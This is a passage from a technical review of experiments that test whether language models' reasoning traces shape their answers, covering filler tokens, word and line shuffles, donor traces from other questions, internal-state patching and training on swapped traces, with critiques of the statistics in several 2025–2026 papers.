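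Checking is itself reasoning, so traces that follow the same plan can still differ in content. Each model also determined the length of its own traces, so even with the plan fixed, a longer trace may indicate a harder attempt, which could hide a small benefit of length.

The other experiment used less natural text to get tighter control. Wang and Reid had models rewrite traces in a concise and a verbose form. They then used an algorithm that compared the calculations, and a language model acting as judge, to verify that the rewrites kept the calculations and their order of dependence. Before asking for the answer, they replaced every number in the rewrite with a placeholder so that the model could not copy the result.

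The verbose version did better in 25 of 32 combinations of model and task under at least one of the two checks, which is a generous criterion. Where both checks applied, both showed a benefit in 12 of 20 combinations, and the benefit was typically one to four points under the language-model judge. The checks had opposite biases, since the algorithm rejected more of the verbose rewrites and the judge accepted more of them.

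Under a stricter form of number redaction, the verbose version's advantage grew by a median factor of 3.24 on four arithmetic benchmarks. Wang and Reid take this as evidence that the prose itself helps, though they treat the result as a stress test. But after redaction the two versions no longer carry the same information, so the larger gap can't be due to length alone. With its numbers hidden, the concise trace about the pens shows only that some number times another equals a third, while a verbose version would still mention sales, rent and days.

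They also measured how unnatural their rewrites were. In speculative decoding, a technique for speeding up generation, a model accepts or rejects text that another model has drafted, and tends to reject tokens to which it assigns a much lower probability than the drafter did. In a pilot, the models rejected the first token of all 335 verbose rewrites, even when the drafter was the same model with a different prompt. This shows only that the model would have begun differently, not how unnatural the rest of the rewrite was for it. Dots are presumably even more unnatural, and any text the model would not have written itself has the same problem.

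### Padding a trace that already works

Wang and Reid included filler in a separate experiment on GSM8K word problems, which did not use number redaction. They had a model rewrite reference solutions at four lengths, averaging from 19 to 285 words. For the filler condition, they padded the 19-word version with fluent text that contained no reasoning. They meant to match the length of the longest version, but the padded traces averaged about 119 words, closer to the third version's 139.

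The 19-word trace alone raised accuracy by 5 to 73 points over answering directly, depending on the model. Padding it with filler changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points. The 139-word version beat the padded trace by 2 to 25 points on all six models, though it was only slightly longer. Wang and Reid conclude that filler recovers none of the benefit of a longer explanation. That holds for five of the models, but Mistral-7B gained 4.9 points from padding, about a sixth of what it gained from the 139-word version.

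This result is compatible with the gains that Baherwani and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. Baherwani and colleagues compared filler without any reasoning to an immediate answer, while Wang and Reid added filler to a trace that already contained the main steps. Once "12 x 3 = 36" is in the text, the model has less left to compute, so extra room for computation helps less.

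The tasks also differed. Multiplying two four-digit numbers involves many small products that a model can compute in parallel, which filler allows. In a word problem, each step tends to depend on the previous one. Differences between the models may also explain part of the gap in results, since the largest gains from filler came from frontier models, while Wang and Reid padded traces for models with at most 32 billion parameters.

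Neither study directly compares a full trace with filler that replaces it, as a faithfulness test must. The two studies could be connected by testing the same models on the same questions under four conditions: no trace, filler alone, a concise trace, and a concise trace with filler. If filler helped only when there was no trace, that would support the explanation that written steps already do most of the computation that the extra tokens would otherwise allow.

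## Shuffling the words and sentences of the trace

Filler removes a trace's vocabulary along with its reasoning. A shuffle keeps the vocabulary and destroys only the order, so it is a closer match to the original. How close depends on the size of the pieces, as the trace about the pens shows:

| Unit shuffled | Kept properties | One possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Count of each token | 0 3 = 5 is 6 1 3 x 0 The 3 5 - 1 6 = 0 3 2 answer 5 x 6 0 3 = 1 |
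| Word | Count of each word and whole number | = 30 is x 150 6 36 The 12 = 5 answer - 30 150 x 36 3 = |
| Three-word block | Word counts, and the order inside each block | 30 30 x - 6 = The answer is 12 x 3 150 5 = 150 = 36 36 |
| Line | Word counts, and the order inside each line | 30 x 5 = 150 / The answer is 150 / 12 x 3 = 36 / 36 - 6 = 30 |

The first row assumes a model that treats each digit as a separate token, as some models do. Shuffling sentences gives the same result here as shuffling lines, because every line is one sentence. In a wordier trace, a line may hold several sentences, so shuffling lines preserves more of the original order than shuffling sentences.

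A shuffle can also add things that were not in the trace. The block shuffle above contains "The answer is 12", and the line shuffle makes 30 the last number instead of 150.

### What is left in a bag of words

The null hypothesis for a word shuffle is that the model answers the same way after any two texts that contain the same words the same number of times. If shuffling barely lowers accuracy, word order matters little. The meaning of the trace may still matter, because the shuffled words still convey a lot of meaning.

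The word-shuffled trace about the pens contains 150 twice. A reader who knows the question can set aside 12, 3, 6 and 5, which appear in the question, leaving 36, 30 and 150 as candidates for the profit.

An example from Wang and Wei is even easier to decode. The question gives P(A) = 0.8, P(B) = 0.5 and P(A ∪ B) = 0.9, and asks for P(A ∩ B), with ten options. The trace contains only five numbers, and three of them come from the question. The other two are 1.3 and 0.4, and a probability can't be 1.3. Someone could pick the right option from the shuffled words without following any of the algebra. (The model in the example picked 0.2, so it didn't do this.)

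### Restoring the order block by block

In their main experiment, Wang and Wei had a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters write traces for 1,500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with up to ten options. A weaker Qwen model with 14 billion parameters then read each trace, intact or shuffled, and had to reply with only a letter. Its accuracy was:

- 49.9% without a trace;
- 69.6% with the words shuffled;
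- 78.3% with three-word blocks shuffled;
- 83.5% with the sentences shuffled;
- 84.2% with the trace intact.

The order of the sentences was worth 0.7 points, which is small enough to be sampling error. To measure how quickly accuracy recovers as the blocks get longer, Wang and Wei use a ratio called gap recovery. Writing A(n) for accuracy with blocks of n words,

GR(n) = [A(n) − A(words)] / [A(sentences) − A(words)].

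For three-word blocks this is (78.3 − 69.6) / (83.5 − 69.6) = 8.7 / 13.9, or about 0.63, so keeping each word next to one or two of its original neighbours recovers most of what the word shuffle lost. They conclude that a trace helps a reading model mainly through its vocabulary and the words that occur close together, and much less through the logical order of its sentences.

A gap recovery of zero does not mean that the text was useless. The scale starts from the word shuffle, which had already produced 19.7 of the 34.3 points that the intact trace added. Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, uses a scale that starts from no trace:

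retention = [A(shuffled) − A(none)] / [A(intact) − A(none)].

On this scale, the word shuffle retains 0.57 of the gain, three-word blocks 0.83 and the sentence shuffle 0.98.

The recovery figure also varies between versions of the paper. A version titled *What Makes Chain-of-Thought Work at Probe Time?* gives 0.72 for the same models, benchmark and block size. It also covers three other pairings of writer and reader and two other benchmarks. It reports that recovering more than half the gap takes blocks of two or three words, but in its table these lengths were enough in only 8 of the 12 combinations of pairing and benchmark. The other four needed blocks of five or eight words.

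The results for models reading their own traces are the most relevant to faithfulness, because in the main experiment a weak model received conclusions from a stronger one. On MMLU-Pro, three-word blocks recovered 0.73 of the gap for the stronger Qwen model reading its own traces, but only 0.35 for the weaker one and 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini. Some ratios are noisy because they divide by a small gap. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, GPT-4o-mini's gap recovery was 0.45 for two-word blocks, 0.26 for three and 1.48 for twenty.

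### Controls for the block experiment

To test whether any text on the right topic would help, Wang and Wei replaced each trace with a Wikipedia passage on a similar topic, cut to the trace's length. The average gain was zero or slightly negative. This rules out length and general relevance as explanations for the gain from shuffled words, although some passages were probably poor matches because they came from a collection of only about 12,000 paragraphs. The words of a trace seem to help because the writer chose them while working on that particular question.

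Another possibility is that language models can read almost any scrambled text. To test this, Wang and Wei removed the trace and shuffled the question in the same way, leaving the options intact. The model needed much longer blocks to recover its accuracy, so it does not tolerate scrambling equally in all text. But the comparison somewhat favors the trace, because a trace contains repetition and the model can use the intact question to interpret the fragments. A model reading a shuffled question has neither advantage.

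Wang and Wei's third control tested whether accuracy depended on copying a stated answer from the trace. They deleted sentences such as "therefore the answer is C", which made up 3% to 11% of the text, and accuracy hardly changed. This rules out reliance on explicit declarations, but the answer may still appear elsewhere in the trace. The trace in the probability example ends with "1.3 − 0.9 = 0.4", which gives the answer without any phrase that their filter matches.

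They therefore also deleted the correct value wherever it occurred. Accuracy fell moderately, but most of the gain from the trace remained. Replacing the correct value with another option's value lowered accuracy more, but the model seldom chose that option. So copying the value can't explain most of the gain. The task may still have been easy, since a trace that breaks off at "1.3 − 0.9 =" leaves only a subtraction.

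They also had a language model compress each sentence to a phrase of 5 to 15 words, dropping most of the connecting language. The compressed traces were 85% to 90% shorter and kept nearly all of the benefit on two of the three benchmarks. A model therefore doesn't need complete sentences to use a trace, but the compressed text still contains the main facts and relations, which are a large part of the trace's meaning.

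### Larger models and harder problems

In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) ran similar shuffles on three models reading their own traces: OLMo-3.1 (32 billion parameters), GPT-OSS (120 billion) and DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion). They used the benchmarks AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), CodeElo (programming) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions with four options).

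They let the models answer in two ways. In free answering, the model could write whatever it liked after the trace. In immediate answering, the researchers began the answer themselves, for example with "Thus, the answer is". With intact traces the two methods gave almost the same accuracy, but without a trace, DeepSeek solved 46.3% of the AIME problems in free answering and none in immediate answering. A model that answers freely can solve the problem again and hide the damage from a shuffle, so they relied on immediate answering. These are the accuracies in percent:

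| Benchmark | Model | No trace | Random words | Words shuffled | Lines shuffled | Intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | OLMo | 0.0 | 0.0 | 77.7 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| AIME | GPT-OSS | 4.0 | 3.3 | 62.2 | 90.9 | 91.3 |
| AIME | DeepSeek | 0.0 | 2.7 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 88.7 |
| CodeElo | OLMo | 7.6 | 14.8 | 0.2 | 46.3 | 55.9 |
| CodeElo | GPT-OSS | 21.8 | 21.3 | 31.1 | 43.4 | 50.2 |
| CodeElo | DeepSeek | 0.0 | 20.6 | 27.2 | 61.0 | 63.5 |
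| GPQA | OLMo | 35.9 | 22.2 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 58.1 |
| GPQA | GPT-OSS | 44.4 | 38.9 | 55.6 | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| GPQA | DeepSeek | 47.0 | 47.5 | 69.7 | 78.8 | 78.8 |

Chen and colleagues state that shuffling lines lowers scores by less than 0.5 percentage points across all models and all three domains, but their table supports this only for AIME and for two of the three models on GPQA. On CodeElo, the losses are 9.6 points for OLMo, about 7 for GPT-OSS and 2.5 for DeepSeek. OLMo also loses 2.5 points on GPQA, which could be chance, but its 9.6-point loss on CodeElo is about 2.7 times the standard error, even ignoring the extra precision from using the same problems in both conditions.

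They also report that tolerance for shuffling is nearly identical in OLMo before and after instruction training, and infer that it comes from the first stage of training. The similarity holds on AIME, but on CodeElo, shuffling the lines lowered the earlier version's score from 53.2% to 37.9%.

Order probably matters more for code because the answer is a long, ordered text, whereas an AIME answer is a single whole number. A trace for a programming problem may contain a draft of the program, and shuffling its lines breaks the draft. Shuffling the trace's words is worse. When this was done, OLMo solved almost no problems, fewer than it solved with no trace.

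The AIME traces are also very repetitive. In one that Chen and colleagues print, the model states the answer, 70, seven times, in lines such as "Thus answer 70." Shuffling the lines leaves all seven statements intact. OLMo's accuracy stayed at 78% after the shuffle, which therefore shows that it could find the answer in a disordered text. The same model scored zero without a trace, so the unchanged accuracy is not evidence that its answers didn't depend on the trace.

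Shuffling tokens instead of words breaks up the words, which shows how much the intact words were contributing. When Chen and colleagues did this, AIME accuracy fell to 1.3% for OLMo, 3.3% for GPT-OSS and 16.3% for DeepSeek.

### What the random words control for

The random-word baseline replaces each word with one drawn according to word frequencies. Chen and colleagues describe these as the frequencies "of the reasoning chain", which is ambiguous. If they drew from each trace's own words, they were sampling with replacement, which for a long trace produces a very similar bag of words to shuffling. An answer that occurs seven times in a trace would be missing from fewer than one in a thousand resampled traces. It would then be hard to believe that accuracy on AIME was close to zero with random words but between 62% and 90% with shuffled ones.

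More likely, they pooled the frequencies over many traces, so the random text had ordinary mathematical vocabulary but mostly the wrong numbers for the problem. If so, the comparison rules out an effect of general vocabulary and shows that the models depended on words specific to the question. The experiment is then evidence that some of the content matters, though readers could easily take it as evidence that the content doesn't matter.

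### Removing several things at once

Chen and colleagues also masked characters in GPT-OSS's traces on AIME by replacing them with black squares. Masking every letter raised accuracy from 91.3% to 96.0%, while masking every digit and every occurrence of the answer reduced it to zero. They conclude that prose is redundant and numbers are indispensable.

AIME answers are numbers, so masking all the digits also hides the answer. Masking the answer alone left accuracy at 73.3%, so masking the other digits caused the further drop to zero. Zero is also below the 4% that the model scored without any trace, so the masked text itself may have lowered accuracy, for instance by leading the model to write black squares.

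Combining changes is more informative than making them one at a time. Shuffling the lines of an otherwise intact trace lowered GPT-OSS's accuracy by 0.4 points. With the question removed from the context and all the letters masked, shuffling the lines lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 54.0%. Order seemed dispensable in the first comparison because the question and the prose could make up for its loss. Any test that removes one property at a time from a redundant text has the same problem, because each property may seem unnecessary even though the model uses all of them.

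To test whether the model just picks the most frequent candidate, Chen and colleagues inserted the sentence "Thus answer: 123." up to three times as often as the true answer occurred. Accuracy stayed at 91.3% with the lines in order and fell from 90.9% to 86.3% with the lines shuffled. These results rule out simple counting, but the test is mild because 123 was the same for every problem and had no connection with the surrounding calculations. A wrong total from a plausible mistake would be harder to reject.

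### The position of the answer

In small models, most of the loss from shuffling can come from moving the answer line. Garcia also found this effect by corrupting the answer line. Liu tested models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on GSM8K and found that shuffling or reversing the steps preserved 68% to 87% of the gain from the trace. Keeping the answer step at the end while shuffling all the others recovered 99% of the lost accuracy for a Qwen model and 93% for a Llama model.

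On a logical deduction task with letters as answers, the same two models retained only 44% and 21% of the gain after a shuffle. The tasks differ in several ways, so the answer format may not fully explain the difference. Still, it would be a mistake to generalize from school arithmetic to reasoning as a whole. A test of whether order matters should also keep the answer line in its original position.

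### Using a shuffle to score reliance

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, turn line shuffling into a score for how much a trace influences the answer. They argue that deleting steps or inserting errors changes the information in a trace, while reordering preserves the information in each step. If ℓ(z) is the average log-probability per token of the original answer after trace z, and z₁ to z_M are shuffled versions, the score is

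F = ℓ(z) − (1/M) Σ ℓ(zⱼ).

They keep only shuffles that differ enough from the original order, as measured by Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. This filter is reasonable for a score, but it would not give a valid permutation test because the remaining shuffles do not generally form a group.

A high F is evidence that order affects the answer, possibly through the position of the answer line. A low F is much harder to interpret, because F measures only dependence on order, and a trace can influence an answer in other ways. On AIME, for example, an accuracy version of this score would be zero for OLMo, although the model solved no problems without its trace.

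F did improve the model when used as a training reward. Yu and colleagues rewarded a small Gemma model for high F as well as correct answers, and it scored 46.8% on unfamiliar puzzles, compared with 41.8% when they rewarded only correctness and format. In a separate test, when a planted hint had changed its answer, the model trained with F acknowledged the hint 34.0% of the time, compared with 20.2% for the best alternative. These results make F a promising reward, but they don't show that a trace with a low F was irrelevant.

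*Reasoning or Fluency?* (2026) raises the same difficulty with another statistic. When a researcher uses the model's confidence to choose among candidate solutions, shuffling the sentences hardly affects how often the choice is right. The paper takes this as a sign that confidence doesn't capture the causal links between steps. It could also mean that the sentences contain enough information in any order.

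Even when shuffling leaves the answer unchanged, the model's internal states may still reflect the order. *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) shuffled the rules in puzzles whose answers don't depend on rule order. Across 16 models, the internal states of more accurate models distinguished the orderings more clearly.

### Shuffles that keep neighbouring pairs

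Shuffling a trace in blocks keeps neighbouring words together within each block but separates them at the boundaries. A stricter shuffle would preserve the exact number of times each word follows each other word. Biologists need such shuffles for RNA because the stability of a folded molecule depends heavily on which bases are adjacent. A plain shuffle changes how often each pair of bases occurs, so a difference in stability between the real and shuffled sequences could be due to that change alone.

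One option is to generate a new sequence by drawing each symbol according to what tends to follow the previous one. As *Detection of non-coding RNAs on the basis of predicted secondary structure formation* explains, this matches the original counts of adjacent pairs only approximately. Theiler and Prichard call such sequences typical realizations, and call those that match exactly constrained realizations. In 1985, Altschul and Erickson published a method for generating the constrained kind, which chooses uniformly among all sequences with the original pair counts.

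Jiang, Anderson and colleagues (2008), in *uShuffle*, illustrate the idea with the sequence AATAT. Draw a point for each letter and an arrow for each adjacent pair: one from A to A, two from A to T and one from T to A. Any route that starts at the first letter, ends at the last and uses every arrow once (an Eulerian path) spells out a sequence with the same pair counts. To find such a route at random:

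1. For each letter except the one where the route ends, choose which arrow it will use last. These last arrows must lead to the end from every letter. Here, the last arrow out of A has to go to T.
2. Shuffle the remaining arrows out of each letter.
3. Walk from the first letter, always taking the next unused arrow on the current letter's list.

If A's list is A, T, T, the walk gives AATAT. If it is T, A, T, the walk gives ATAAT. The list T, T, A would end the walk at T with the arrow from A to A unused, and the rule about last arrows excludes it. The choice is uniform only if the last arrows are drawn at random from all the sets that work. Altschul and Erickson did this by trial and error, and Jiang and colleagues use a faster method.

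Pethel and Hahs (2013), in *Exact test for Markov order*, count the possible sequences with Whittle's formula:

N = (∏ Fᵢ! / ∏ Fᵢⱼ!) × C.

Fᵢⱼ is the number of times symbol j follows symbol i, and Fᵢ is the total number of arrows out of i. The fraction is the number of different ways to order the arrows, and C, which comes from a determinant, is the share of those orders that complete the route. For AATAT, the product is 3 × 2/3 = 2. For Pethel and Hahs's example of twelve binary digits, it is 100 × 4/5 = 80.

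### When almost no shuffles are left

The trace about the pens has 19 words, numbers and symbols if we ignore the line breaks. A plain word shuffle can produce about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ different texts. Keeping the pair counts reduces that to four, including the original. With the line breaks put back, the other three are:

```
12 x 3 = 30        12 x 5 = 36        12 x 5 = 30
30 x 5 = 36        36 - 6 = 30        30 x 3 = 36
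36 - 6 = 150       30 x 3 = 150       36 - 6 = 150
The answer is 150  The answer is 150  The answer is 150
```

With four arrangements, the p-value for this trace can't be less than 1/4. A model that copies the answer line will give 150 every time, so all four will tie. If the test did find a difference, the false equations might be the cause, since these shuffles change the trace's content as well as its order.

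Combining questions helps with the first problem. Three traces with four arrangements each allow 64 combinations, which lowers the minimum p-value to 1/64. But if the researcher also keeps the counts of three-word sequences, the original is the only possible arrangement of the trace about pens, because every adjacent pair of words in it occurs exactly once. The test would have no power however many such traces were combined.

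Pethel and Hahs found the same loss of power in simulations of ordinary data. They generated sequences of four symbols in which each symbol depended on the previous four, and tested them against surrogates that kept all counts of runs of up to four symbols. The test detected the extra dependence 99% of the time with 200 symbols, but only 4% of the time with 50, no better than its allowed false-alarm rate. A trace of a few hundred words draws on a vocabulary far larger than four, and many of its word pairs occur only once, so shuffles that preserve word pairs may have little power even on long traces.

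### Choosing looser constraints

The solution is to preserve something less specific than exact pairs, using the kind of cost function that Schreiber minimized for time series. For example, a researcher could label each word as a number, an operator, an equals sign or ordinary text, and define

E(z′) = Σ |Nᵤᵥ(z′) − Nᵤᵥ(z)|,

where Nᵤᵥ counts how often a word of type u comes directly before one of type v. Swapping words by simulated annealing then looks for arrangements with E near zero. If the researcher holds the answer line and the layout of the equations fixed and moves only the other numbers, E is exactly zero and the trace about the pens has 90,720 arrangements instead of four.

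This is a proposal for adapting the method. As with amplitude-adjusted surrogates, any remaining mismatch could itself cause a false rejection. The constraints also need to be chosen carefully. For example, a strong penalty for unnatural text, with another language model judging the fluency of each arrangement, would put back the meaning that the shuffle was supposed to remove. This is because the most fluent arrangement of a trace's words is often the trace itself, or something that means the same.

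## Swapping in traces from other questions

Shuffled text doesn't read like anything a model would write. A donor trace does, because it is a genuine trace that the model wrote for a different question. Suppose the model has also solved this problem: a cinema has 8 rows of 9 seats, 12 seats are out of order, and there are 4 shows a day. How many tickets can it sell? The researcher could put that trace in place of the one about the pens:

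```
8 x 9 = 72
72 - 12 = 60
60 x 4 = 240
The answer is 240
```

This donor has the same grammar, layout, length and sequence of operations as the original. Only the numbers and the link to the question have changed. The null hypothesis is that the model answers the question about the pens the same way after any of its own traces of this length, whichever question it wrote them for. The earlier explanation of permutation tests used an invented table of four questions and four traces, which describes this kind of experiment.

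### Other reasons for a changed answer

If the model now answers 240, it must have used the donor trace, since nothing in the question leads to 240. But it may have used only the last line. The probability of 150 would fall about as far for a model that copies the answer line as for one that follows every step. Recording which wrong answer the model gives also helps, because 240 points to the donor's result, while an unrelated number suggests that the swap disrupted the model in another way.

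Deleting the answer line doesn't always remove the answer from the trace. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) gives models traces that other models wrote for the same question, with the final answer removed. Some of those traces still contained the correct answer, just as the cinema trace would still contain "60 x 4 = 240". (The reading model sometimes got these questions wrong anyway, so models don't always copy an answer that appears in the trace.) If the researcher deletes the donor trace's answer line, the original trace has to lose its answer line too, because otherwise the two traces differ in both their reasoning and whether they have an answer line.

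The donor trace is also obviously about the wrong topic. If a question about pens is followed by a trace about cinema seats, the model may treat the trace as a mistake and start again, or become less confident overall. A trace that is on-policy for one question can be badly off-policy for another. Accuracy may even fall below its level with no trace, in which case part of the drop comes from harm done by the donor rather than from losing the original.

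A trace does not seem to do much harm just because another model wrote it. In *Reasoning that Travels* (2026), models that read complete traces by other models, written for the same question, came close to the accuracy of the model that wrote them. The average gap was 0.17 percentage points on competition mathematics, 0.46 on MMLU-Pro and 3.63 on a set of logic puzzles, where answers in the wrong format caused part of the gap. A useful control for any donor experiment is therefore to also swap in a different trace for the same question. If that leaves the answer unchanged but a trace from another question changes it, the act of swapping does not explain the change.

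Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, exchanged traces that a model had written for the same question in different languages. Each swapped trace still addressed the question, but in another language. Because a trace in Yoruba might also contain worse reasoning, they repeated the exchange with all traces translated into English. Even with an identical trace, accuracy depended on the language of the question. The effect of a trace from another question may likewise depend on how well its surface form fits the new question, apart from its content.

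### Matching the donor to the original

Researchers can reduce these problems by choosing donors that resemble the original, but each kind of matching has a cost.

- **Length.** Matching on length rules out the number of tokens as an explanation. It also matches difficulty to some extent, because models write more on harder problems. The cost is a smaller choice of donors.
- **Topic.** A donor about another shop is less jarring than one about a cinema, but it may contain usable information. If the other shop sells 12 notebooks a day at 3 dollars, its trace includes the correct value 36. It may also show the model how to solve this type of problem. Both would make the original trace look less important than it is.
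- **Answer format.** A donor that ends in "C" is a poor substitute in a question that asks for a number. On questions with four options, though, a model that copies the donor's letter will be right about a quarter of the time by luck.
- **Difficulty.** This requires a measure of difficulty, such as the number of operations in a solution. Most natural questions don't come with one.

Excluding donors that state the correct answer prevents lucky matches, but a model that copies the donor's answer will then score zero, which is worse than guessing. The exclusion also invalidates the permutation test when the original traces state the correct answers, because it rules out the original pairing.

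It would be more informative to do the opposite and use only donors that state the same answer as the original. The question about the pens would get a trace from another problem whose answer is also 150. If the model's confidence in 150 stayed the same, the stated answer would be enough to explain its response, but if its confidence fell, something else in the trace would matter too. Such donors are easy to find for multiple-choice questions but rare for questions with numerical answers.

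These restrictions quickly shrink the pool of traces available to swap in. Dividing 128 traces into ten length bins leaves about 13 in each. Also matching on one of four answer letters leaves about three, and adding two levels of difficulty would leave one or two, including the original trace.

The closest possible donor comes from an altered version of the same question. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, for example, the model writes a trace from one version of the evidence and answers from another. If the rent were 8 dollars, the trace about the pens would end in 140. An answer of 140 to the original question would then come from the trace, and 150 from the question. In one of the paper's set-ups, the trace follows the evidence as the model's own reasoning. In another, it comes before the evidence in the user's message. The trace's position is worth reporting in any test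 that uses donors, since a model may rely more on its own reasoning than on text from a user.

### Swapping whole traces

Sullivan and Koller (2026) swapped in traces from other questions to check whether their models relied on their own traces at all. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* mainly studies the odd language that models develop when training rewards only correct answers. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and were trained on GSM8K.

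For each model they collected 128 pairs of a trace and an answer, and sorted the traces into ten bins by length. They then gave each question five donor traces from the same bin as its own. If aᵢ is the answer the model gave to question qᵢ after its own trace zᵢ, and zₖ is a donor, the score is the average of

P(aᵢ | qᵢ, zᵢ) − P(aᵢ | qᵢ, zₖ).

The score uses the model's own answer, whether or not it is correct. This suits an experiment that tests whether the answer depends on the trace, because an answer can depend on a bad trace.

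The average drop was positive for every model, ranging from 0.05 to 0.92 (p < 0.001 in each case). The smallest drop had a standard deviation of 0.146 across 128 questions, so its standard error is about 0.013. The drop is small, but the evidence that it differs from zero is strong. It came from a group of Gemma checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different points in training) that also stood out in a companion test. In that test, the probability of the final answer rose for nearly all the other models as they read more of the trace.

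Sullivan and Koller infer that the models "are not performing invisible reasoning", by which they mean hidden computation that uses the trace's tokens as room to work and reaches the answer regardless of their content. If the trace only provided that room, a donor of similar length would work as well as the original. The drops show that it doesn't, so the content of the trace matters somewhere.

The result does not rule out some hidden computation alongside the use of content. Suppose the probability of 150 is 0.20 without a trace, 0.35 with a donor trace and 0.90 with the model's own trace. The donor test gives a drop of 0.55, although 0.15 of the gain came from having any trace of that length. A donor could also hide such a gain. If the cinema trace pulled the model towards 240 and lowered the probability of 150 to 0.05, extra room for computation would appear to have no benefit. Comparing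 the donor result with filler and with the no-trace condition, which the companion test includes, would help to separate these effects.

The drops also don't show which content in the trace matters. For Qwen, they were mostly between 0.84 and 0.92, so the original answer's average probability was usually at most about 0.16 after a donor trace was swapped in. A model that only copied the donor trace's result could produce drops that large.

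### Swapping one step at a time

A donor can replace a single step instead of the whole trace. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, did this to test whether models use what they write after settling on an answer. To estimate when a model settles, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output layer to internal states from earlier layers to get a provisional probability for the answer. They looked for steps where this probability had stopped changing while the trace continued.

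They tested 1,733 such traces from 51 combinations of model and benchmark. In each trace, they replaced a settled step with text of the same length from a settled step in another trace and left the rest intact. As controls, they made replacements at a step one or two places away and at a random step elsewhere in the same trace. Then they asked for a short answer.

| Step replaced | Change in accuracy | p-value |
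|---|---|---|
| After the answer had settled | −0.002 | 0.78 |
| Neighbouring step | −0.020 | 0.013 |
| Random step | −0.021 | 0.007 |

Without the controls, the change of −0.002 in the first row might only mean that replacing any single step has little effect. Replacing the settled steps did less damage than replacing neighbouring steps (p = 0.039) or random ones (p = 0.028), though neither difference is strong evidence.

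The controls also show a limit of the test. Replacing a random step lowered the score by only about two percentage points, but the rest of the trace, including any stated answer, was still intact. As with other tests done when the model reads a trace, an unchanged answer would not show that the step was useless when the model wrote it.

A p-value of 0.78 can't establish Li and colleagues' claim that the models "actively ignored" the settled steps. Their figures imply a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points and a 95% interval from roughly −1.6 to +1.2 points. That interval includes losses nearly as large as those at the control steps, so the effect may not be negligible.

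The results for individual benchmarks are a bigger problem for the claim. Replacing a settled step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points on PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems (p < 0.0001), and raised it by 9.7 points on a task about tracking shuffled objects (p = 0.0006). Both results would survive a correction for testing seven benchmarks. Neither change should have occurred if the models had ignored these steps. The average near zero therefore conceals effects in opposite directions. Li and colleagues treat PrOntoQA as an exception, which they attribute to the tight dependence between steps in that kind of problem. The gain on the object-tracking task also needs an explanation, and some of the original steps may have been misleading.

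### Matched patches of internal states

Donor text always brings some meaning of its own. In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) changed the model's internal states instead of the text of the trace. They ran a model with and without a trace, then copied states from the run without a trace into the other run at the positions of the trace tokens, one layer at a time. They measured how much this lowered the log-probability of a reference answer.

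Overwriting internal states can do damage wherever it happens, so this method needs a baseline as well. The matched control overwrites the same number of randomly chosen positions outside the trace, and the result is an average over several random draws. With D for the drop, the index for a layer is

(D_trace − D_control) / (D_trace + D_control).

Negative drops and negative results count as zero. The index is also zero if both drops are tiny, and the denominator has a minimum value so that small drops don't produce a large ratio.

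If patching the trace lowers the log-probability by 0.6 and the control lowers it by 0.2, the index is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Drops of 0.06 and 0.02 would also give 0.5 if they were above the minimum values, even though they are a tenth as large. The index therefore measures how specific the damage is to the trace, not how much the trace matters.

The control matches the number of positions but not their contents. In a model that processes tokens from left to right, the states at the question's tokens can't depend on a later trace. If the two prompts are identical up to the trace, overwriting those states changes nothing, so including them in the random draw would weaken the control and make the index too high. A stricter control would choose only positions where the two runs differ.

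On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that need several facts, the average index across layers was 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, 0.0065 for phi-4, a larger model without the same reasoning training, and zero for Qwen3-4B. These rankings are uncertain because the layer profiles in the paper cover only 20 questions per model, and two different models have identical entries in every column of the results table, which looks like a copying error.

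Sathyanarayanan and colleagues explain that the index can be low even when the model's answer depends on its trace. Attention can move information from the trace to other positions in an early layer, and patching the trace positions in a later layer would then have no effect.

### Training on the wrong traces

Some researchers swap traces in the training data instead of in the prompt. They pair each problem with another problem's trace, keep the correct answer, and train a model on the result. This tests what a model can learn from, but not what a trained model uses. Training only on irrelevant traces encourages a model to answer without using their content, whereas a model trained on correct traces might depend on them completely.

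Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, swapped traces between mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Their traces were logs of A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest path, so a program could check every step. They trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. On new mazes of the same type, the model trained on correct traces found a valid path 79.9% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the model trained on swapped traces and 10.0% for a model trained on solutions alone.

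Swapped traces had a larger advantage when the models were trained on a different type of maze. On cave-like mazes unlike those in training, the model trained on swapped traces scored 95.4% and the one trained on correct traces scored 62.1%. A second pair of models, with different random starting parameters, had a smaller gap in the same direction, 87.8% to 66.3%.

In a smaller experiment with 50,000 mazes, accuracy fell as the share of swapped traces rose from zero, then recovered as the share approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than meaning. Training on a mixture gives the model no way to predict whether a trace will be relevant, which may hurt accuracy more than training on traces that are never relevant.

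They also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a model that had already learned from ordinary text, on 50,000 mazes with the traces in plain English. They present the results as largely consistent with the others, but the baseline changes the picture:

| Training data | Same type of maze | Mazes with long corridors | Cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1.3% | 1.3% | 14.5% |
| Solutions only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
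| Correct traces | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Swapped traces | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

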